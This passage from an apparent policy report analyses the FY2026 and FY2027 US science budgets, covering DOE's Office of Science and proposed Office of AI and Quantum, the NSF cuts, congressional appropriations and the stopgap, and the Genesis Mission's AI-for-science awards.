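The supplement comes from the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, a 2021 law that funded roads, power lines and energy projects over several years. DOE leaves it out of its FY2026 total, but the Energy Sciences Coalition includes it. So does the American Geophysical Union, a society of earth and space scientists, in the post *FY27 President's Budget Request, Largely A Repeat* (bwebster, 2026).

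Official documents also mix up the figures. In its budget justification for the Office of Science, DOE gives the fall from FY2026 as $1,111.2 million in the tables but $1,101.2 million in the text. The second number is the fall from FY2025. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) leaves the supplement out of the office's total but includes it in the figure for basic energy sciences, which brings that division's cut to 20 percent.

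Any of these figures can serve as a starting point. The $8.25 billion is better for comparing one regular appropriation with the next, while the $8.4 billion is closer to what the office's researchers had to spend in FY2026. The $150 million difference is small compared with the total cut, but it is more than DOE would cut from high energy physics.

### How the same request can be a cut and an increase

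The Republican-led House Science Committee told its members that the request would increase funding for the offices under Gil by $116 million. That is correct, but the request would also cut the Office of Science by 13 percent.

| Office under Gil | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,250 | 7,139 |
| Office of AI and Quantum | 0 | 1,200 |
| Office of Technology Commercialization | 13 | 27 |
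| Office of Fusion | 0 | 10 |
| Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8,263 | 8,378 (+1%) |
| Total without the $1,200 million | 8,263 | 7,178 (−13%) |

The increase depends entirely on $1.2 billion for the new Office of AI and Quantum. Congress had already provided that money in the 2021 infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks of companies that make and use hydrogen fuel. DOE had not yet committed all of the hub funding. The White House proposed moving $1.2 billion of the uncommitted money to AI and quantum computing and another $3.5 billion to power plants and transmission lines, according to a summary from BCSE (2026), a clean energy business group. DOE counts both amounts in the budgets of the offices that would spend them but subtracts the combined $4.7 billion at the bottom of the table, so its overall total excludes them.

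If Congress agreed to all of this, Gil's offices would have about 1 percent more to spend in FY2027. The increase would still be real, because money previously set aside for hydrogen can buy the same supercomputers as new money.

For researchers, though, the 13 percent cut describes the request better. The hydrogen money would go to computers rather than to the researchers who lost their grants, and it can be spent only once, whereas each year's appropriation tends to become the starting point for the next. If Congress accepted the request, the Office of Science would begin the FY2028 negotiations from $7.1 billion, and the new office would need to find another $1.2 billion.

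The House committee also wrote that the White House had "reallocated" the $1.2 billion from the Office of Science. DOE's footnotes show that it is instead leftover hydrogen money from the infrastructure law. But the cut to the Office of Science is nearly the same size, and the White House could have asked Congress to use the money to prevent that cut rather than spend it on computers.

### What the $1.2 billion would buy

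The Department of Energy (DOE) created the Office of AI and Quantum in late 2025 to run the Genesis Mission, and Congress gave the office no money of its own for FY2026. According to DOE's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the office would coordinate the program across the department, help train people, and track performance.

Most of the $1.2 billion appears to be for three AI supercomputers, Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The laboratories announced in the fall of 2025 that they would install Lux and Equinox during 2026. DOE would therefore spend part of the money on running machines it already expected to have and on upgrading their sites. It also wants to use the money to acquire computers and equipment through partnerships with companies.

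The office would spend some of the rest on quantum computers, which use the behavior of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers too long. DOE says today's quantum computers are orders of magnitude short of what scientists need. It plans to explore running competitions with the Office of Science that would reward companies for demonstrating a quantum computer good enough for research.

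DOE does not say how much would go to each of these. It assigns the whole $1.2 billion to its Washington headquarters in a single line, although the Office of Science's budget separately lists a request for $1.5 million to upgrade utilities at Argonne. The office that would receive the $1.2 billion was only a few months old, which may explain the lack of detail, but Congress has little to judge the request by. The House's energy and water spending bill left the office unfunded.

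New computers would at least ease the shortage that Gil complained about. DOE expects the new office to rely on the supercomputer centers at both laboratories to install and manage the Genesis machines. The computing division of the Office of Science already operates those centers.

The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* adds up AI spending across all DOE offices. The total would more than double, from $889 million in FY2026 to $1.97 billion in FY2027. Without the new office, it would fall by 13 percent, to $769 million, mainly because of reductions in nuclear security and in energy technologies such as vehicles. AI spending in the Office of Science would stay almost level, at about $370 million, and the office's spending on quantum research would rise from $329 million to $395 million.

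If DOE planned to pay for AI by taking money from physics and biology within the Office of Science, as the charge of a "Genesis tax" implies, the office's AI budget should grow. Under the request, it would not. Quantum research would gain $66 million, a small part of the $1.11 billion the office would lose. The labels are somewhat loose, since a materials project that uses a little machine learning might or might not count as AI. Still, the request looks more like a cut to science alongside a large purchase of computers than a transfer of money from one to the other.

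### The National Science Foundation

The White House proposed a much deeper cut at NSF, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists a total of $4.86 billion because it adds $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, which Congress would have to fund outside the annual process. The ship money would not support the agency's ordinary grants, so the relevant figure for most researchers is the cut of about 55 percent, which excludes the ship.

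NSF had not yet divided its FY2026 money among programs, so it compared the request with its plan for FY2025, when it had $8.83 billion. That figure excludes $234 million in construction money that Congress had labeled as emergency funding and Trump canceled, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* explains. Dollar amounts in the table are in millions.

| | FY2025 plan | FY2027 request | Change |
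|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 1,548 | 515 | −67% |
| Education | 1,197 | 428 | −64% |
| Geosciences | 1,021 | 426 | −58% |
| Computer and information science | 933 | 346 | −63% |
| Biology | 795 | 225 | −72% |
| Engineering | 738 | 185 | −75% |
| Technology and partnerships | 618 | 350 | −43% |
| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 150 | 0 | −100% |
| AI, across all fields | 965 | 655 | −32% |
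| Quantum science, across all fields | 365 | 231 | −37% |
| New awards | 7,400 | 2,900 | −61% |
| Share of proposals funded | 19% | 8% | |
| Graduate students paid from NSF money | 40,200 | 13,000 | −68% |

The White House's request would cut NSF's spending on AI by about a third, even though AI is one of the agency's two top priorities. AI's share of the budget would rise from 11 to 17 percent only because almost everything else would shrink faster. The request would cut both AI and related fields, whereas Ramzanali feared that the government would protect AI while cutting the fields around it.

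Under the request, a university scientist's chance of winning an NSF award would drop from about one in five to one in twelve. NSF would make only 2,100 research grants, compared with 5,800, though the average grant would rise from $192,000 a year to about $219,000. The agency expects nearly as many proposals as before, so researchers would spend about as much time writing them.

NSF estimates that the number of people involved in its programs would fall from 305,400 to 94,100. More than half of the people in the larger figure are schoolchildren and their teachers, so the drop of roughly 211,000 includes many people who are not scientists. The number of senior researchers would fall from 50,900 to 17,700, and the number of postdoctoral researchers from 4,500 to 1,000. The 40,200 graduate students in the table include anyone NSF money helps to pay, so that figure is higher than the 21,000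 students for whom NSF is the main supporter.

NSF would also close its directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences. The Ecological Society of America (2026) objected that the directorate's research had played "a central role in developing artificial intelligence". "Central" is probably too strong for a directorate with less than 2 percent of NSF's money, though cognitive science did influence early work on neural networks. NSF says it would move continuing grants that match the administration's priorities to other directorates, and gives behavioral and cognitive science as examples.

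NSF's overview includes a paragraph on Genesis. The agency promises to support automated experiments and very large datasets that scientists in many fields could use to train AI, but gives no dollar figure. DOE needs much of this from a partner. The money would have to come from a budget that would cut the main programs for physics, biology and engineering by at least two-thirds each.

The outlook for the National AI Research Resource is unclear. In its FY2026 request, NSF said it would continue the pilot version as a test for a full national system. NSF does not mention the resource in the overview of its FY2027 request, where it refers more generally to AI-ready data and computing infrastructure. The computer science directorate would spend $96 million on research infrastructure of all kinds, down from $136 million. NSF would also spend $81 million on building a new supercomputing facility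 for academics, which would help eventually, but not in time for students who need AI chips next semester.

### NIH, NASA and the standards agency

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, would receive $41 billion, 13 percent less than in FY2026, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. The White House also proposed eliminating parts of NIH, including its institute for minority health and center for international research. NASA's budget would fall by 23 percent to $18.8 billion, and its science budget by 46 percent to $3.9 billion, according to figures bwebster compiled. These cuts are larger in dollars than the Office of Science cut, but they would affect Genesis less directly, because most of the program's original challenges were in energy, physics and national security.

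The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the proposed cut to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards for industry, at 54 percent. That percentage can mislead, because about two-thirds of the reduction comes from dropping $663 million in one-time projects that members of Congress had added in FY2026. NIST's budget for AI would rise by $17 million, nearly all of it for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models.

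NIST would also lose a $175 million program that helps small and midsize manufacturers adopt better technology. The program already has a network of centers that could teach these firms to use AI, so cutting it is strange if Jeffrey Ding is right that the spread of AI through the economy matters more than any single breakthrough.

### The administration's reasons

The White House said it was ending research on climate change, which it called part of the "Green New Scam", while protecting AI, quantum science and fusion. This explains the proposed cut to biological and environmental research, which is about 40 percent of the reduction at DOE's Office of Science, but not the proposed cuts to materials science and nuclear physics.

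NSF described its request as a response to "a constrained fiscal environment". Its web page, *FY 2027 Budget Request*, adds that the agency is eliminating "woke" grant programs that funded diversity projects. DOE gave a similar reason for ending an initiative for universities that serve minority students. But diversity programs were a small part of either agency's spending, and NSF's largest cut in dollars would be to mathematics and the physical sciences. Despite the constraint NSF cited, the White House was asking for roughly $440 billion more for defense, and the whole cut to NSF would cover about 1 percent of that increase.

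The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) says the department is ending wasteful spending and concentrating on the president's priorities. One of its examples is a new government-wide rule against spending federal money on academic journal subscriptions and most publication fees, on the grounds that taxpayers have already paid for the research. Many people who want science to be free to read would agree with the complaint. But DOE's laboratories run mostly on federal money, and if they lost access to the journals, so would the AI agents that Genesis is meant to have for searching the scientific literature.

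A better argument for the request is that industry now pays for most American research, so the government should concentrate on work that companies will not do. That principle is reasonable, but many of these cuts conflict with it. Companies have little reason to pay for nuclear physics or decades of atmospheric measurements, and they already spend heavily on AI supercomputers.

### How much a request can predict

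A budget request is good evidence of what the White House wants because officials have to choose what to protect. For FY2027, they chose AI computers, quantum research, fusion and construction projects already under way. They had made nearly the same choices a year earlier, when they asked for $7.09 billion for the Office of Science and $3.90 billion for NSF, so the FY2027 figures were probably not just a starting point for negotiation.

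A president's budget request is a poor predictor of what Congress will provide. According to NSF's published figures, requests for the agency ranged from $3.9 billion to $11.4 billion between FY2018 and FY2026, while appropriations ranged from $7.8 billion to $9.9 billion. Congress gave NSF more than Trump requested every time and less than Biden requested every time. The FY2026 request was nearly $5 billion below what Congress provided.

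The White House's intentions can still affect research after Congress rejects its proposed budget, because agencies decide how to divide much of their funding. An agency whose leaders asked to close a program may be slow to award that program's grants.

### The priorities memo for FY2028

Every year the White House tells agencies which kinds of research to favor in their next budget requests. The September 2025 memo for FY2027 put AI and quantum computing first, as Axios reported in *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The memo for FY2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), came out on July 21, 2026. It put foundational research first and called it "the bedrock" of American leadership in science. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, which puts together the president's requests.

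The White House told agencies to treat Genesis as "a central R&D priority", to prepare their data and instruments for AI, and to give students and small teams easier access to computing. It asked for AI projects that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. It also called for steady funding to run research facilities, and said an agency that wants to cut this funding significantly should justify the cut. These requests are close to what Gil's critics had been asking for.

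Kratsios and Vought complain that the physical sciences and engineering have declined as a share of federal research, and they encourage agencies to raise both the share and the amount. This is also hard to reconcile with the FY2027 request. Three months earlier, the White House had proposed cutting mathematics and the physical sciences at NSF by a larger percentage than the agency as a whole, which would have lowered their share of its budget from about 18 to 13 percent. The proposed cut to engineering was even deeper.

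The two men may have changed their minds, or they may have been thinking mainly of medical research, where they say much of the growth in non-defense spending has gone. But they tell agencies to favor the physical sciences only "within budget guidance levels", the limits that Vought's office sets for each agency. If an agency's limit is low enough, it can follow the memo by giving physics a larger share and still spend less on physics than before. Under the FY2027 request, AI at NSF would likewise get a larger share of the agency's budget but less money.

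The memo accompanied a longer report by Kratsios, *Science: A New Golden Age*. The report argues for supporting individual scientists rather than what the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) called "legacy institutions". AIP's *White House science vision puts individuals before institutions* (2026) reports that agencies had 90 days to plan for some of the changes, including studies of which programs work best and new ways to award grants. These changes could make research more productive at any level of funding, but they do not determine how much funding there will be. The limits that Vought's office gives agencies are normally confidential until the president's next request, due in early 2027.

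## What Congress did with the requests

The White House's proposed cuts for FY2027 largely repeated those it had sought for FY2026, most of which Congress rejected in January 2026. So when Gil spoke at CSIS in April, the deepest cuts in the news were proposals for FY2027, and both NSF and the Office of Science had close to their usual budgets.

### The budget for 2026

Congress funded DOE, NSF and NASA through one package of three spending bills. The House passed it on January 8 and the Senate on January 15, according to Eos' *Science escapes largest cuts in latest budget bills* (2026). Trump signed it later that month, nearly four months into the fiscal year.

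The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars and come mostly from Zhang's *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (2026) and e-mc2.gr's *Congress set to reject Trump’s major budget cuts to NSF, NASA* (2026). ARPA-E is a DOE agency that funds high-risk energy technology.

| | FY2025 | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | Change requested | Change enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
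| Office of Science | 8.24 | 7.09 | 8.40 | −14% | +2% |
| NSF | 9.06 | 3.90 | 8.75 | −57% | −3% |
| NASA science | 7.33 | 3.91 | 7.25 | −47% | −1% |
| ARPA-E | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −57% | −24% |

The $8.40 billion for the Office of Science includes the $150 million from the 2021 infrastructure law. Without it, the office's budget was almost flat, which is a small cut after inflation. NSF's FY2025 figure includes the construction money that Trump canceled. Without that money, the agency's budget fell by less than 1 percent.

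The 7 percent cut that Deborah Ross cited in December 2025 matches the reduction requested for DOE as a whole, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis *One Year into the Trump Administration*. The White House wanted a cut twice as deep at the Office of Science.

Congress accepted some reductions. The American Association for the Advancement of Science estimated that the Senate's bills included $188.3 billion for research across the government, 21 percent more than the White House had requested but 3.6 percent less than in FY2025, Higher Ed Dive reported.

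Within the Office of Science, Congress gave the computing division the largest percentage increase, 7.7 percent, and told it to lead DOE's AI work. Biological and environmental research lost less than 2 percent. Congress funded the offices that existed before DOE's recent reorganization, so the new Office of AI and Quantum got nothing.

Congress also tried to control how agencies used the money. NSF could not cut any of its directorates by more than 5 percent from the FY2024 level. Agencies had to keep paying universities at existing rates for indirect costs, meaning the buildings, utilities and administration behind a research project. In a report accompanying the bill, Congress sought to stop DOE from ending grants for no longer fitting its priorities, the reason DOE had given for canceling hundreds of clean energy awards.

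### The House bills for 2027

A House subcommittee took up the energy and water bill on May 15, 2026. Chuck Fleischmann, the Tennessee Republican who leads the subcommittee, called the Office of Science one of his "really high priorities" (Kuo, 2026, *House Appropriators Pass the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Energy and Water Appropriations*). His district includes Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come mainly from Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*. The FY2026 column includes the infrastructure money.

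| | FY2026 | FY2027 request | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,400 | 7,139 | 8,525 |
| Basic energy sciences | 2,678 | 2,146 | 2,779 |
| Biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | 800 |
| NSF | 8,750 | 3,960 | 7,000 |

The House committee's $8.53 billion for the Office of Science is nearly $1.4 billion more than the White House requested. It is $275 million more than the office's regular FY2026 appropriation and $125 million, or 1.5 percent, more than everything the office received that year. The 1.5 percent increase is probably too small to keep up with inflation. The committee also supported the office's research on earth systems, which the White House wanted to cut by about three-quarters.

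The committee endorsed the Genesis Mission but gave no money to the Office of AI and Quantum, for which DOE had requested $1.2 billion. It also asked DOE for more detail on the mission's costs and the infrastructure it needs, which was fair, given that DOE had put the whole $1.2 billion on a single line.

The White House wanted to take the $1.2 billion from the hydrogen hubs. FAS reports that both chambers had included the hubs in their own plans to move infrastructure money in FY2026, then spared them in the final negotiations, only three months before the White House made its request. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, had objected to such transfers in general, arguing that Congress should cancel unused money rather than find new uses for it.

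If the House figures became law, DOE would have more money for ordinary science but none set aside for the office that coordinates Genesis. It would have to pay for most of the program out of the Office of Science, as it did in FY2026. The House plan is better for researchers than the White House's request, but it makes the dispute over a "Genesis tax" harder to settle, because AI and physics projects would draw on the same account. A separate budget line for Genesis would at least let Congress see what the program costs.

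NSF did much worse in the House. The committee that writes its bill proposed $7 billion, a cut of $1.75 billion, or 20 percent, according to *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward with Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*. Part of the reason may be that the subcommittee has to divide a fixed total among NSF, NASA, the FBI and the Census Bureau, which is preparing for the 2030 count. It may also matter that NSF has no laboratory like Oak Ridge in the chairman's district.

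Ramzanali's worry about the two agencies therefore also applies to the House bills, though less strongly. The bills would give DOE slightly more money while cutting a fifth of the budget of the agency that trains many of the people DOE needs.

The energy and water bill was ready for debate by the full House in late June, as Picon (2026) reported in *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*. A month later, both chambers were leaving for summer recess with little visible progress on the spending bills, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

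### The Senate bills for 2027

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its energy and water bill and its science bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year and nine days after the midterm elections. According to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the science bill would give NSF $8.8 billion, with AI and quantum science among the fields the money should support.

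The more exact figure is $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. That is about 1 percent above NSF's FY2026 budget and $1.83 billion above the House committee's figure. Splitting the difference would give NSF about $7.9 billion, a cut of roughly 10 percent. The previous year's negotiations ended closer to existing funding than that.

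The committee's announcement gives no amount for the Office of Science. Stand Up for Science found that the Senate kept most civilian research accounts near their FY2026 levels. If the office follows that pattern, it would receive about $8.4 billion. The two chambers would then have little to negotiate on DOE science and would bargain mostly over NSF.

The Senate committee also went further than the House in directing NSF. It rejected the plan to close the social science directorate, which the House bill does not mention, and set requirements for publishing calls for proposals on time. These are still early positions. The text of the science bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), is labeled a draft for markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

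### The stopgap law

On September 1, the House approved a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap funding bill that the Senate had already passed, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. Trump signed it the next day. It funds the government through December 11, so there was no shutdown on October 1.

At last year's rate, a program that received $100 million in FY2026 has roughly $20 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. Existing grants continue to pay out. But Section 104 of the law bars agencies from starting new programs unless Congress makes an exception, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026).

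The Office of AI and Quantum had no funding last year, so funding at last year's rate gives it nothing. It cannot yet begin spending the $1.2 billion the White House requested for it, whatever Congress eventually decides. Genesis itself is at less risk, because DOE was already paying for it from other accounts in FY2026 and can continue to do so.

During a stopgap, agencies may award new grants in existing programs, but officials do not know how much money those programs will have. NSF's final total could be $7 billion or $8.8 billion. An official who commits money at the higher rate all autumn might have almost nothing left for new grants by summer if Congress adopts the House's lower figure. A cautious official would pay continuing grants first and hold back new ones, so a stopgap tends to delay science even when it does not reduce total funding.

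For most researchers, the stopgap is still better than the White House's request. It lets NSF spend at last year's rate, which is more than twice the rate under the request. It also protects the research that the White House wanted to shrink and delays the new office it wanted to create.

Congress also used the stopgap to freeze the White House budget office's rewrite of the general rules for federal grants. Stand Up for Science points out that the Senate's full-year bills would keep the existing rates for indirect costs but do not explicitly pause that rewrite. A final deal could therefore make agencies' funding more certain while leaving the grant rules less certain than they are under the stopgap.

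By November 30 another stopgap looked likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said he was hearing only about an extension into February or March, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The White House reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. An extension to March 31, halfway through the fiscal year, would leave agencies six months to award whatever the final law had added.

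Science is a small part of this negotiation, so disputes over other issues can delay the research budget even if neither side opposes research. The White House wants more money for defense and for its Golden Dome missile shield, and by mid-November it was also asking for $50.1 billion to modernize air traffic control. According to the University of Washington, which follows Congress for its staff and students, some Democrats wanted to secure an end to the Iran war before agreeing to any final funding deal.

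### A law to make Genesis permanent

Gil told Axios in June that he was having "very active discussions" with members of both parties in both chambers about writing the program into law. He did not name a bill or sponsor, and Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

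A program authorized by law can outlast the president who began it, as the quantum program from Trump's first term did. Once a program has buildings, staff and supporters in several states, it is hard for a later president to abolish. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 authorized DOE to set up quantum research centers. DOE opened five in 2020, and they continued under President Biden. The law authorized money for them only through 2023, but Congress has kept funding them, and the House committee included $125 million for them in its FY2027 bill.

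But a law of this kind only authorizes spending without providing the money, and Congress often appropriates much less than it has authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in FY2024, but Congress appropriated $9.06 billion. This is presumably why Gil asked for larger appropriations as well as a law.

Sponsors would also have to decide who runs Genesis. The White House gave the job to a new office under Gil, while Congress told the computing division to lead DOE's AI work. By July the program had spread to 20 agencies, so several committees would probably want a say. For now, Genesis depends on an executive order and on a House committee's approval in a report that covers one year.

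### The new majorities

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. The University of Washington expects Senator Patty Murray of Washington to chair the Senate Appropriations Committee. Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut is the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee and would normally chair it.

If Congress extends the stopgap into February or March, Democrats could control the House by the time Congress finishes the FY2027 bills. The majority that proposed $7 billion for NSF would then be out of power, making a figure near the Senate's more likely. Democrats would also write the first drafts of the FY2028 bills, starting from the White House's next request.

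Democrats will still need Republican votes. The University of Washington put the likely Democratic majority at 54 to 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Ordinary spending bills generally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to pass one and at least 11 to override a veto. Trump could also refuse to sign a spending bill he disliked and accept another stopgap or a shutdown instead. *Nov. Elections May Bring Little Relief For Scientists Plagued By Trump* (Society of Environmental Journalists, October 2026) cites policy experts who saw no guarantee that a Democratic Congress would meaningfully increase research funding.

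The larger change may be in oversight. Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and what to investigate, and a majority can issue subpoenas. In July, Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee said that DOE's lawyers had contradicted Energy Secretary Wright's denials that politics played a part in canceling projects. From January they can demand the documents. They could also demand Genesis spending records, including any that show how much DOE has taken from other programs.

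Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, has set out an agenda for the House Science Committee that includes climate science (Curwood and Doering, 2026, *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*). That agenda could help the atmospheric measurements that the White House wants to end and that Genesis needs for water forecasts. The committee would also handle much of any bill to make Genesis permanent. Several of its Democrats have welcomed the program, so Gil may still find partners there. They would probably want protections for other research in return.

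### What an appropriation leaves to the agency

These figures don't show where the money ends up. Congress puts most of the detail, such as the amounts for solar or wind research, in an explanatory statement that accompanies the spending law, not in the law itself. Agencies follow the statement by custom.

DOE broke with that custom in FY2025. FAS found that the department moved more than $1 billion away from core clean energy programs, against Congress's most recent directions. DOE released its spending plan more than three-quarters of the way through the year, which left Congress little time to respond. DOE can therefore make a large change in how it spends its money without changing the total. The money in this case belonged to the energy efficiency office, not the Office of Science, so the finding does not show that DOE treated physics or biology the same way.

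The explanatory statement also does not specify how much each national laboratory should get. Even when Congress holds the Office of Science's budget flat, a laboratory whose work fits the administration's priorities could gain funding while another loses staff.

Putting a limit in the law itself is stronger, though it may not be enough. According to Stand Up for Science, Senate appropriators wrote in November that the administration had not complied with earlier limits on cuts to NSF's directorates. NSF was also slow to spend its $8.75 billion appropriation. By mid-April 2026, about three months after Congress had given it a nearly full budget, it had awarded 613 grants, about a fifth of the usual number for that point in the year, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026).

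## Where the Genesis money has gone

The Genesis Mission has no budget line of its own, so DOE's announcements are the best public record of what it has spent. The department announced awards in December 2025, July 2026 and October 2026. In July the White House also announced a far larger sum, $5 billion, which combines several kinds of funding.

### The December 2025 awards

On December 10, 2025, DOE announced more than $320 million for AI in science, 16 days after Trump signed the Genesis executive order. An agency normally needs months to choose winners, so DOE must have begun much of this work before Genesis existed. Zhang noted that some of the awards came from competitions that opened in 2024.

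The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) describes four initiatives. The American Science Cloud received $40 million, and the national laboratories on its award list are Oak Ridge, Fermilab, Berkeley and Jefferson Lab. Another $30 million went to Argonne for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, whose teams are building AI models that several scientific fields can share. DOE also funded 14 projects in robotics and automated experiments, and 37 smaller efforts to prepare data and develop models.

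About two-fifths of the money, $126 million, went to Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing, according to figures from Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm. DOE started that program in 2001 to help scientists write software for supercomputers. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on Genesis, also lists $16 million for DIII-D, a decades-old fusion experiment in San Diego. He concludes that DOE "recolored" existing funding as Genesis.

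He is right about much of the money, but some of it was new to DOE. The July 2025 law that provided $150 million for scientific AI models also provided $115 million for AI at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains nuclear weapons. If the December awards used all of the $150 million and none of the NNSA money, DOE's ordinary budget covered the other $170 million. Congress approved the new money four months before Trump created Genesis.

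### The $293 million call

The Department of Energy opened its first competition designed for Genesis on March 17, 2026. The department's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) offers each Phase I team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and each Phase II team $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply for either phase, and Phase I teams can compete for Phase II money later.

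The first deadline, for Phase I applications and letters announcing a Phase II proposal, was April 28, but on April 20 the Department of Energy moved it to May 1. Gil spoke at CSIS on April 8, in the middle of the application period, when he had a program to promote and no winners had been chosen.

Gil said Phase I would let small teams demonstrate scaling laws for their data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. A scaling law describes how much a model improves as it learns from more data. If a team doubles its measurements and the model's errors fall by a predictable amount, DOE has a reason to pay for a much larger dataset. DOE would spend at most $750,000 per team to find out whether this happens.

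Lockwood writes that DOE essentially required teams to include an industrial partner, which had to sign a legally binding letter of commitment. Earlier DOE programs had asked only for nonbinding letters of support. The call was so broad that DOE publicly advertised for reviewers. Lockwood thinks this was probably because most of the usual reviewers were applying for funding.

The source of the $293 million is less certain. Lockwood believes DOE took it from the research budgets of its program offices, renamed it, and made researchers compete to get it back. He doesn't cite a document, but his account fits the FY2026 appropriation, which had no separate money for Genesis. It also fits a copy of the call, which lists the Office of Science and five other DOE offices, including those for nuclear energy and the electric grid, as participants.

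### The July selections

DOE announced 278 selections on July 22. It said that none of its earlier funding calls had drawn as large a response.

The Department of Energy published these totals for the July round:

| | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

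Universities lead 60 percent of the projects, a big change from December, when most of the money went to national laboratories. Companies are the largest group of participants but lead very few projects, which would make sense if most teams had to include a company.

The largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to Prometheus, a nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory. The project's goal is to use AI to halve the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of running one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The award is four times the maximum DOE had advertised for Phase II.

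Gil put DOE's contribution to the July awards at more than $250 million. Subtracting Prometheus's share leaves about $190 million for 277 projects, an average of roughly $690,000 each. That average is within the Phase I range, so nearly all of the July winners are probably small teams with nine months of funding. Winners also get access to the Genesis platform, including AI models and supercomputer time, which may be worth more to some of them than the money.

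### The October awards and the fellowship

On October 8, DOE added six Phase I projects and 12 Phase II projects. The Phase II awards total $159 million and average $13 million, near the top of the range.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects, but the announced numbers add up to 296 (278 + 12 + 6). The difference is trivial, and DOE may have added a project between the two announcements or made a counting error.

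Even if every Phase I team received the minimum of $500,000, the July and October awards would total about $360 million, more than the $293 million that DOE had offered. The most likely explanation is that the larger awards run for three years and DOE is counting money it expects from future appropriations. If so, a cut in FY2028 could still affect projects that DOE has already announced.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) announces up to $100 million for universities to train about 100 doctoral students in both AI and a scientific field. Each student would spend time at a national laboratory or DOE research facility and with a company. DOE says only $20 million is for FY2027 and the rest depends on Congress.

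The fellowship is generous, at up to $1 million per student over four years, including the universities' administrative costs. But NSF would have funded about 27,000 fewer graduate students under the cuts the White House proposed, and a hundred fellows would replace less than half a percent of them.

### What the funded projects do

By October, DOE's announcements had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The projects are more modest than the new name suggests, and several depend as much on ordinary measurements as on AI.

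Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, will build a digital twin of SPARC, its demonstration fusion device. SPARC is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, heated to more than 100 million degrees. The plasma can become unstable within thousandths of a second and damage the chamber wall, so operators want to test new settings on a computer first. Detailed simulations can take days, but an AI surrogate could be fast enough to help operators choose settings between experiments.

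After each experiment, the team can compare the twin's prediction with what the instruments recorded and correct the model. Until SPARC produces its own data, the team must train the twin on simulations and data from other tokamaks. Government-funded machines such as DIII-D have supplied much of the world's data on how plasmas behave, so a private company's AI project may rely heavily on public research.

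The University of California San Diego leads a project on RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions and does many other jobs in the cell. The shape an RNA strand folds into affects what it does. AI became very good at predicting protein shapes partly because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures in one public database, but they have far fewer structures for RNA. The San Diego team plans to make the RNA database five times larger and use it to train models, which could help design hardier crops and useful microbes.

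Most of the new information in this project will come from experiments. The models can then suggest which RNA strands to study next, but they have little to learn from without enough measured structures. DOE's decision to pay for the database therefore counts in Genesis's favor, since critics worry that the program will fund AI but not data collection.

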